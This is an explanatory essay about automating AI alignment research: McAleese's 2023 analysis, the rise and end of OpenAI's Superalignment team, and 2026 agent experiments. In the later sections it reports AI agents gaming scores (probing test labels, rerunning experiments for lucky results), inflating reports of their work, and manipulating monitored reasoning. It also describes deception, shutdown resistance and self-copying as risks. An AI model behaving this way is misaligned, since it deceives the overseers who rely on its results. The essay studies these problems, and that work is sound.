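# Stephen McAleese's 2023 analysis of automating AI alignment research, and what happened after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended

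## What was OpenAI's plan, and what happened to the team?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People have done most of that work so far, but some AI companies want to hand part or all of it to AI systems, called automated alignment researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started a team called Superalignment to build one. On 10 August 2023 Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who writes on AI safety, published "Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?", an essay on whether the plan could work, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. OpenAI disbanded the team nine months after the essay, but both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic still pursued the idea afterwards.

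### Why human feedback was not enough

In 2023 developers mostly aligned chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the Superalignment team's best-known paper, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the reward model would learn to predict their guesses.

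Jan Leike, who co-led the team, explained the alternative, scalable oversight, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. Scalable oversight means using AI to help judge work that people cannot reliably judge alone. In the simplest version, one model writes code and another critiques it. People are bad at finding bugs but fairly good at confirming a bug that someone points out, so the critique lets them supervise a wider range of work. In recursive reward modeling, a person and an AI assistant supervise a new system on a harder task, that system helps with the next round of judging, and the process repeats with harder tasks.

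The scheme requires evaluating work to be easier than producing it. Leike thought this held for alignment research too, since recognizing a good paper is easier than writing one. Filan worried that the loop could produce assistants that learn to write critiques that merely sound good to people. Leike called the concern valid and proposed a way to measure the problem. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original. They would then check how often the model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A model that can detect many more flaws than it reports is a bad assistant. Experts don't have to supply the right answers for this test, which matters in a field where they disagree so much, but someone must still confirm that the planted flaw makes the answer worse. Leike admitted to Filan that "ground truth"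 was too strong a term for what this gives.

### The July 2023 announcement

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. They wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning it within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute and have it help align stronger systems. This approach is called bootstrapping, in which a weak, roughly aligned AI helps align a stronger one, and the process repeats.

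Three jobs stood between the team and a first automated researcher it could trust:

1. Find a training method that still works on tasks people struggle to evaluate. This meant scalable oversight, plus an understanding of how models carry over what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the result by automating the search for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model.
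3. Stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and checking that the methods catch them.

OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. Because the pledge was based on what the company had in July 2023, the effort's share would shrink as OpenAI's total compute grew. Leike and Sutskever set a demanding standard for success in a footnote, saying they would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

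Leike told Filan that the automated researcher would take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace the team's members one by one, and people would move to the tasks that were left. The largest gains come late in that process. If AI does 90% of the work and output is limited by how fast people do the other 10%, each person's output rises tenfold. At 99% it rises a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Leike wanted to reach 99% or 99.9%.

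Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, like coding an experiment, running it and reading the results. Leike expected the AI industry to automate those anyway. The team's job was to automate the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight or how to make progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Leike aimed for so much research at once because he thought a sudden acceleration in AI progress was "reasonably likely". If it happened, he thought alignment could keep up only if automated researchers did thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years of work a week would take about 52,000 people working full time, and the Superalignment team had about 25 members when it ended.

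Filan objected that a system creative enough to solve alignment, and knowledgeable enough about how AI goes wrong, already sounds dangerous, so aligning it might be most of the problem. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question, and that the system would not need long-term goals. It could do small, self-contained tasks, like reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could chain the tasks together. Filan still objected that working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the research. Leike suggested putting the broader aims in the prompt and having people judge whether each suggested direction looked good. That works only as far as people can judge research directions, and scalable oversight was supposed to overcome that limit.

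Leike's worst case was a model that pretended to help while pursuing something else. He therefore wanted to keep some tests out of training so that they would give independent evidence. For the stress tests, he suggested training a model to lie consistently in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as getting a pointless Python command to run, and seeing whether the team's methods exposed the lying.

The team planned backward from a mid-2027 deadline. It wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. The timetable depended on a capable enough model, which Leike was not responsible for building. The team had tried hard to get GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, to do alignment research, and Leike reported that it "was just not very useful". If no better model came, the deadline would slip, but Leike thought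 the problem would also be less urgent.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

The team's most relevant result came in December 2023. People supervising a superintelligence would be supervising a model more capable than themselves, which nobody could test yet. Burns and colleagues ran a substitute experiment with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the same large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for its performance. A large model that only copied the small model's labels would do no better than the small model.

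Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A PGR of 0 means the student scored no higher than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

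GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 standard language datasets when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The students outperformed their teachers despite learning from the teachers' wrong labels. Burns and colleagues explain that a large model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to draw it out. They then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

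Results were weaker on chess puzzles. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost none of the performance gap, though PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Bootstrapping, which passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size, worked better than training the student directly on the teacher's labels. In early trials, however, it gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

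The third setting, reward modeling, matters most for OpenAI's plan because it is the part of RLHF that learns human preferences. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On the invented scale above, a student that recovered 10% would score 63%. An extra round of training on the raw conversations, without the human ratings, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

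Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their setup might make the method look better than it is. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so copying a human supervisor's mistakes may be easy for them, whereas GPT-4 had no special training in imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had read a great deal of human text relevant to the test questions, but no such text will exist for knowledge that no human has. A side experiment slightly reduced the second concern, as image models that had never seen a classification label still did much better than the weak image classifier that supervised them.

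The experiments also differ from the plan in how easily results could be checked. The language and chess questions had known correct answers, and even the reward models could be compared with recorded human preferences. Much alignment research is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear test of success and takes expert judgement to evaluate. The paper gives good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model already has, but much less evidence that weak judges could supervise research.

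### The end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing but publicly regretted it after the staff rebelled, and Altman returned. Kahn (2024) reports in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never came back to work and formally left in mid-May 2024. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* recounts that Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained two days later that disagreements with the leadership over priorities had reached a "breaking point". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

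Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said it got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budget rounds. Five of them said access got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost its one member with enough influence to argue for compute. One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

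The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and this makes their accounts hard to check. Still, they agree on the main point, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise. One source said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team lasted ten months of a planned four years, so OpenAI could argue that most of the 20% was not yet due. That would be a poor defense of a pledge meant to show how seriously OpenAI took the problem, and it does not explain why executives kept refusing the team's requests.

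Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. In the remarks Kahn quotes, they did not address the compute figures. Kahn read the approach they described as focused much more on testing models already in development than on working out how to make future, more powerful ones safe.

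### What OpenAI did with the goal

OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it was meant to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Despite its name, it did not replace the Superalignment team. It had seven members, and by February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it too.

OpenAI later returned to the goal of building an automated researcher, but for AI research in general rather than alignment specifically. In an October 2025 livestream, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, said OpenAI aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and an autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The Information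 described the idea as AI that can do research to improve itself.

That goal is different from the 2023 one. A general AI researcher might work on making models more capable, while an alignment researcher works on making them do what people intend. The two jobs share many skills, and OpenAI now relies on that overlap. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals and argue that OpenAI cannot make enough progress on alignment without AI systems working alongside its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, says more directly that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated alignment researcher. In Leike's terms, OpenAI is automating the engineering that he expected to be automated anyway, and hopes that the same system will also do the work that was supposed to be his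 team's job.

In that September post OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, which is too generous because the figure measures how long the agents ran rather than what they achieved. OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably lag behind such numbers. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so people were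 still making most of the decisions that Leike had most wanted to hand over.

OpenAI now expects its general automated researcher in March 2028, well behind the old schedule. Leike had wanted an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 and the whole alignment problem solved by mid-2027. In September, OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

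Parts of the 2023 program remain in this larger one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which closely resemble the old validation and stress-testing steps. However, Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely less and less on one of its main tools, reading its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, partly because newer models can manipulate that reasoning and partly because they can do more without it. Pachocki still gives first priority to building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

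## What did McAleese argue, and what did he expect?

McAleese wrote *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) a month after OpenAI's announcement, having listened to Leike's interview with Filan. OpenAI's alignment plan then had three parts: better training on human feedback, AI help for human evaluators, and AI that does alignment research itself. The essay is about the third part, which McAleese considered the newest and most speculative. He had at first thought it unpromising because it looked circular. By the end of the essay, he thought it could work but carried many risks.

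### How much faster could research go?

McAleese took Leike's target as one thousand years of research a week and worked out how much of the work AI would have to do. He used Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work no longer takes any time, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − p)

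If AI instantly does 90 of 100 one-hour tasks, people finish the work in ten hours instead of 100, which is the tenfold gain Leike had described. Automating half the tasks only doubles the speed. Doing one thousand years of research in a week requires a speed-up of 52,000, so AI would have to automate 51,999 of every 52,000 tasks, or about 99.998%. People could then spend only about two minutes on each 2,000-hour working year of research.

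That calculation is for a single researcher, but OpenAI had a team. If 25 people share the target of one thousand years a week, each needs a speed-up of about 2,080 times, which requires 99.95% automation. Leike had called for 99% or 99.9%, so at least for this target, the level he called for was closer to what was needed than McAleese's figure suggests.

McAleese thought a smaller gain was more realistic. AI would write whole papers, with experiments and graphs, and people would read and evaluate them. If a paper would take a person 100 hours to write but takes one hour to check, research goes 100 times as fast, which is nearly two years of research a week. The speed-up falls to 10 times if checking takes ten hours, or if only one paper in ten is worth having. An hour is enough to read most papers, but often too little to establish that a result is right.

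The formula also assumes that automated tasks take no time, so its result is an upper limit. Training a model for an experiment can take days, however quickly an AI writes the code. If AI does 99% of the work but is only 100 times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is about 50, not 100. The formula also assumes that the amount of work is fixed, but automation can create new work. In the 100-task example, spending six minutes checking each automated task adds nine hours and cuts the speed-up from ten to about five. But researchers with cheap AI labor could also run experiments they would never have had time for, which the formula doesn't count.

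### Who aligns the researcher?

Developers have to align an automated researcher before they can safely rely on it, but they want one because they don't know how to align advanced AI. McAleese called this a chicken-and-egg problem and pointed out that engineers routinely solve similar ones. For example, a combustion engine only runs if its pistons are already moving, so an electric starter motor moves them for the first few seconds.

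Developers would first use an existing method, such as RLHF or recursive reward modeling, to align a weak AI researcher about as capable as GPT-4. They would then bootstrap from that system to more capable ones. People would do most of the research in the early rounds and mostly supervise in later ones.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because a driver can tell whether the engine has started, while developers may wrongly think they have aligned a system. That misaligned system then helps design the next one. McAleese recognized this problem and wrote that the loop depends on good feedback about how capable and how aligned each system is, and that poor tests or a deceptive AI could break it.

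He also argued that the whole plan depends on the automated researcher being easier to align than a superintelligence. If it is just as hard to align, developers have two equally hard problems to solve instead of one.

He had two main reasons to think the condition holds. One was that the AI researcher could be less capable, and he expected alignment to get harder as capability rises. GPT-4 already knew far more than any human researcher and worked much faster. A system like it could be worse than people at most things but better at finding bugs or analyzing data, and people could judge and steer the work. If the job needs a human-level system, developers could stop at that level and run many copies.

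The other reason was that accelerating alignment research is a narrower goal than maximizing human happiness, so it should be easier to specify, and the results should be easier for people to evaluate. The automated researcher would also only have to serve one person or a small team. McAleese compared it with a "sovereign", a superintelligent AI that would have to act for all of humanity.

The comparison with a sovereign may make the condition look easier to meet than it is. McAleese chose a sovereign because he imagined developers loading the finished alignment solution into one, which would then stop anyone else from building misaligned AI. But OpenAI described its problem as getting a superintelligence to follow human intent, and a superintelligence could also have a narrow task and answer to a small team. The narrower goal would then no longer be an advantage, leaving only the difference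 in capability.

McAleese had doubts about both reasons. He was skeptical that a weak system could do much alignment work, because alignment can require deep knowledge of philosophy, mathematics, machine learning and economics. He also thought the goal of solving alignment might be no easier to specify than happiness, because it may involve hard philosophical problems. He still expected the researcher to be "at least slightly easier" to align than a sovereign.

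### What he thought the plan depended on

McAleese listed four cruxes, the questions on which he thought most disagreements about the plan would turn:

1. How capable does an AI have to be to do alignment research?
2. How hard is it to align the researcher, compared with a full AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general human-level ability) or a superintelligence?
3. How much risk comes with building the researcher?
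4. Can developers solve alignment iteratively, by building a system, finding out what is wrong with it and doing better next time?

He then reduced them to the questions about capability and alignment difficulty. The risk of building an automated researcher depends on how capable and how well aligned it has to be. Iteration also gets harder above a certain level of capability, because a more capable system is more likely to deceive its developers or resist changes.

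This mostly works, but it leaves out a problem McAleese mentioned under iteration: research may be harder to evaluate than people expect. A system could be too weak to deceive anyone and still produce work that experts can't judge, in which case the loop would fail even though the AI was harmless and performing as well as it could.

McAleese plotted the two remaining cruxes on a chart, adapting an existing scale of alignment difficulty. The scale's creator commented that the chart improved on it, and in reply McAleese suggested thinking of alignment difficulty as the slope of a line. If the slope is shallow, more capable systems are barely harder to align, perhaps because they understand instructions and human values better. If it is steep, problems such as deception multiply as systems improve. McAleese thought alignment research could keep up in the steep case only if developers limited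 progress in capabilities.

His expectations in 2023 were fairly specific:

- Systems short of AGI might double researchers' productivity, but he did not expect much more than that.
- Alignment research as a whole is probably AGI-complete, meaning that only an AI with general human-level ability could do it. Many of its sub-tasks, such as generating proofs, may not be. He noted that many AI researchers had once believed chess was AGI-complete.
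- Developers can probably align systems below AGI iteratively, but this could become difficult once systems reach human level.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4 could already speed up alignment research a little. Doing thousands of years of research in a short time with a fully automated researcher would be much harder and riskier.

Systems weak enough to be fairly safe would only double output, while those strong enough for Leike's thousandfold gains would probably be AGI. So for the full plan, McAleese can't rely much on the argument that a weaker system is easier to align. He has to rely on the narrower goal, and he was unsure how much narrower it was.

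### What could go wrong

The most obvious danger was that the automated researcher would be misaligned. It might pursue a distorted version of its goal, or learn to write papers that impress evaluators without being right. Evaluators might disagree about which results are promising, as human alignment researchers already do. A human-level system might also improve itself, resist being shut down, or copy itself onto other computers. In the worst case, McAleese wrote, it could become superintelligent and cause human extinction while gathering resources to solve alignment.

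Even a well-behaved automated researcher could do harm by speeding up the wrong research. McAleese hoped the plan would be a form of differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If solving alignment and building the first AGI would each take ten years, cutting only alignment to one year would probably make the world safer. He thought cutting both to one year would probably make it more dangerous, because governments and regulators would have far less time. Since alignment research and AGI development need many of the same skills, he suggested that the alignment team might have to keep its automated researcher away from colleagues who wanted to use it to build stronger AI.

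McAleese would have preferred to emulate human researchers' brains digitally or to enhance people's intelligence. He thought these routes were safer than automation because people already have human values, but he expected AGI to arrive long before either became possible. He thought having more people work on alignment would be enough if the problem was fairly easy and AGI was far away, and that coordinating to slow AI down would give them more time. But if the problem was too hard for people to solve before AGI arrived, and a slowdown wasn't feasible, he thought automation might be humanity's only hope.

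### Objections

One commenter on *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* thought a lot depends on whether alignment breaks down into repeatable sub-tasks. If researchers already know how to extend some line of work and just need millions of hours of labor, automation is "easy mode". If nobody knows what a solution looks like, developers would have to set an AI to work and hope they recognize a solution when it appears. The commenter worried about how developers would train the AI toward good answers in that case without also encouraging bad ones.

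McAleese agreed that language models were probably better at sub-tasks than at long projects. He added that human researchers are also quite capable of advancing their own agendas step by step, and that AI might be much more creative than people at finding patterns in huge amounts of text. This is a reasonable answer about whether AI can come up with ideas, but it doesn't resolve the commenter's worry about training, since a more creative AI would also come up with more bad ideas that look good. Leike had told Filan that automating the choice of research directions was "highly leveraged" because alignment is still so vague and confusing, but this is also the work where evaluators have the least evidence to judge by.

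Another commenter argued that McAleese had missed a crucial point. Running one human-level AI researcher at human speed might be safe even if nobody understands how it works, but developers who wanted only one such researcher could hire a person. Running thousands at many times human speed creates a new system, which may not be safe even if each part is. For example, one such AI might find an important unknown security flaw every couple of months, while thousands of fast ones could find thousands of flaws and break into almost anything.

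McAleese was not very worried about this. He replied that running more copies gets more work done but doesn't produce qualitatively better work. OpenAI had made GPT-4 by training a new model, not by combining copies of GPT-3, and he considered GPT-4 more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. He also didn't consider companies superintelligent, although they achieve more than any one employee. He thought using several weaker AIs would probably be safer than using one highly capable AI, if they could do the same job. In the same discussion, someone asked why a cluster of human-level minds would start cooperating.

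The reply doesn't address the example of the security flaws, where ordinary work becomes dangerous because there is so much of it. It also creates a problem for McAleese's own suggestion of keeping the researcher at human level and running many copies. That only helps if a large amount of human-level work can solve alignment, and if it can, that much work may also be able to do serious damage.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, criticized OpenAI's plan in July 2023, before McAleese's essay. He compared bootstrapping to a game of telephone. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each AI is trying to align one smarter than itself, and any flaw probably passes to the next. Alignment is also hard to measure even under good conditions, and the last step is to align a superintelligence, which is unlike anything the earlier steps dealt with. As an invented example, if each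 handover preserved 95% of what the developers intended, about 60% would remain after ten handovers.

McAleese assumed the opposite, that each AI researcher would find better methods and so make its successor better aligned. This requires each AI to correct more errors than it introduces. The Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023 suggest that errors don't have to accumulate. However, bootstrapping helped little outside chess, and the experiments did not test whether a model was trying to mislead anyone.

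Mowshowitz had a related objection to automated tests for bad behavior. He argued that if developers keep removing the problems their tests can detect, only problems the tests miss will remain. He expected an automated researcher to become superhuman at spotting problems that resemble old ones but stay worse than people at spotting new kinds. He also argued that a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI, and would be equally able to research how to make AI more capable. He wrote that the plan could still make sense if solving the easier problems lets researchers try many more solutions to the hard ones.

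### The 14% forecast

McAleese was less optimistic than OpenAI but more optimistic than many alignment researchers. He deferred to the forecast on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, that the Superalignment team had a 14% chance of solving alignment in four years.

He was probably referring to the market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* Yudkowsky is a founder of alignment research and one of its best-known pessimists. The market would resolve YES if he believed the team had met OpenAI's goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" by July 2027. The market's creator specified that Yudkowsky's view of what those challenges were would count, not OpenAI's. It would resolve NO if the team dissolved before Yudkowsky thought it had succeeded.

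The team dissolved in May 2024 and the market resolved NO on 20 May. That result is very little evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because a YES required the team to survive, solve the problem and then convince a very skeptical judge. For the same reason, even the original 14% was probably lower than the traders' odds that the approach was technically sound. Another Manifold market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027, had resolved NO three days earlier, more than two and a half years before its deadline.

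The question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a deadline of 30 June 2027 and doesn't depend on the team or on Yudkowsky. Forecasters put the chance of an announcement at 2% in December 2024 and 1% in June 2026. These odds are very low given that an announcement by OpenAI should be easier to get than Yudkowsky's agreement. They apply only to OpenAI's deadline, and automated alignment research could still succeed later or at another company.

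### His 2024 restatement

McAleese summarized his view in a comment in February 2024, three months before the team ended. He still thought bootstrapping was the way around the chicken-and-egg problem, and worried that the loop would break if an AI became deceptive, resisted correction or began improving itself. He wrote that there was no clear answer to whether alignment research can be automated, because it depends on what counts as alignment research. He said AI was already generating test datasets, giving feedback to other models in training and doing simple coding, but that deep, highly creative work across several fields was probably AGI-complete.

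In 2023 McAleese had argued that even an automated researcher with human-level general intelligence would probably be easier to align than other AGIs, because its goal would be narrower. In 2024 he set a stricter condition, writing that building the researcher only makes sense if it is less capable and less general than a full AGI, since otherwise aligning it is just as hard. If the deepest alignment work needs an AGI, a researcher that meets this condition can't do it, and people would have to do that part themselves.

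## How much alignment research can AI now do?

In 2023, McAleese predicted that AI short of general human-level ability might double alignment researchers' productivity but would not raise it much further. He also predicted that such AI could take over sub-tasks but not the research as a whole. The most direct evidence on both predictions comes from Anthropic, where Leike went to work after leaving OpenAI.

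### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong training problem that Leike's old team had worked on in 2023. One number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), measures progress on the problem.

The student and teacher were both small models that anyone can download, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Each copy of Claude worked as an agent that planned and carried out its own steps. It had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the other eight, and a server that returned a PGR for any predictions it submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then chose their own ideas and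 ran their own experiments.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they were free to invent new methods. They could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

One of the agents' methods estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on examples of a given type and combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions to produce corrected labels. The program trains the strong model on those labels, then repeats the correction using the improved model's predictions. This method scored 0.78. The researchers had expected many of the directions that worked to fail. They spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them,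 so on this problem, checking research was easier than producing it.

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to the problem. On a math task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On a coding task, one ran the code it was supposed to judge. Some agents changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified the ones they caught.

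Results on new problems were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made coding results worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one that scored 0.78, so it is unclear whether the best method would have worked on a production model.

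Anthropic had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and cautioned that the result doesn't make its models "general-purpose alignment scientists". But if the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked generally, developers could use it to train models to judge fuzzy tasks, including research.

### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one research problem to ten kinds of bad behavior in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The ten include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and all have public benchmarks (standard tests). They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce each behavior in small open models.

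Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, then choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behavior.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
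5. Receive scores from a separate evaluator and post them for the other agents.

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

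The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Models trained with these methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior in conversation, the trained models did better in almost every case.

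For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and they produced 30 proposals. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

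The people never saw their results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. This difference matters a lot because on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have quickly fixed the method. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest either, but they do show that the search is cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people.

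The agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from. They still had human direction, though, because people had already chosen the failures and validated the benchmarks. The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, which they refined over many rounds.

In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much more encouraging than April's trial on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. Opus 4.8 also scored only slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index, 158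 to 156, so the test tried bootstrapping across a very small gap in ability.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Their approach also can't address failures that nobody can measure yet. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of those attempts became a reported result.

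### When the question is open

Two other studies tested agents on research that people had already completed but the agents had not seen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

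The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken, so coming up with ideas was not the main problem. They then tested those ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented them as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

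The study is small, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI that had worked on their own question. Some may also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it was run on one of the papers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments to get luckier scores, and their reports made the results look better than they were.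 Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it, so models had difficulty both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

Epoch's task and Anthropic's both had a clear numerical score, so having something to measure isn't enough to make research easy to automate. The August agents started from untrained small models with a lot of room to improve, and the literature already contained methods that worked. Epoch started from a strong existing method and asked for an improvement beyond the refinements the models already knew. As one of McAleese's commenters had suggested, automation is much easier when researchers already know how to extend a line of work.

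Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing good evaluations for agents to optimize against. But agents are also bad at designing evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had models design new evaluations for staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pseudonymous frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that people must also decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to measure, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

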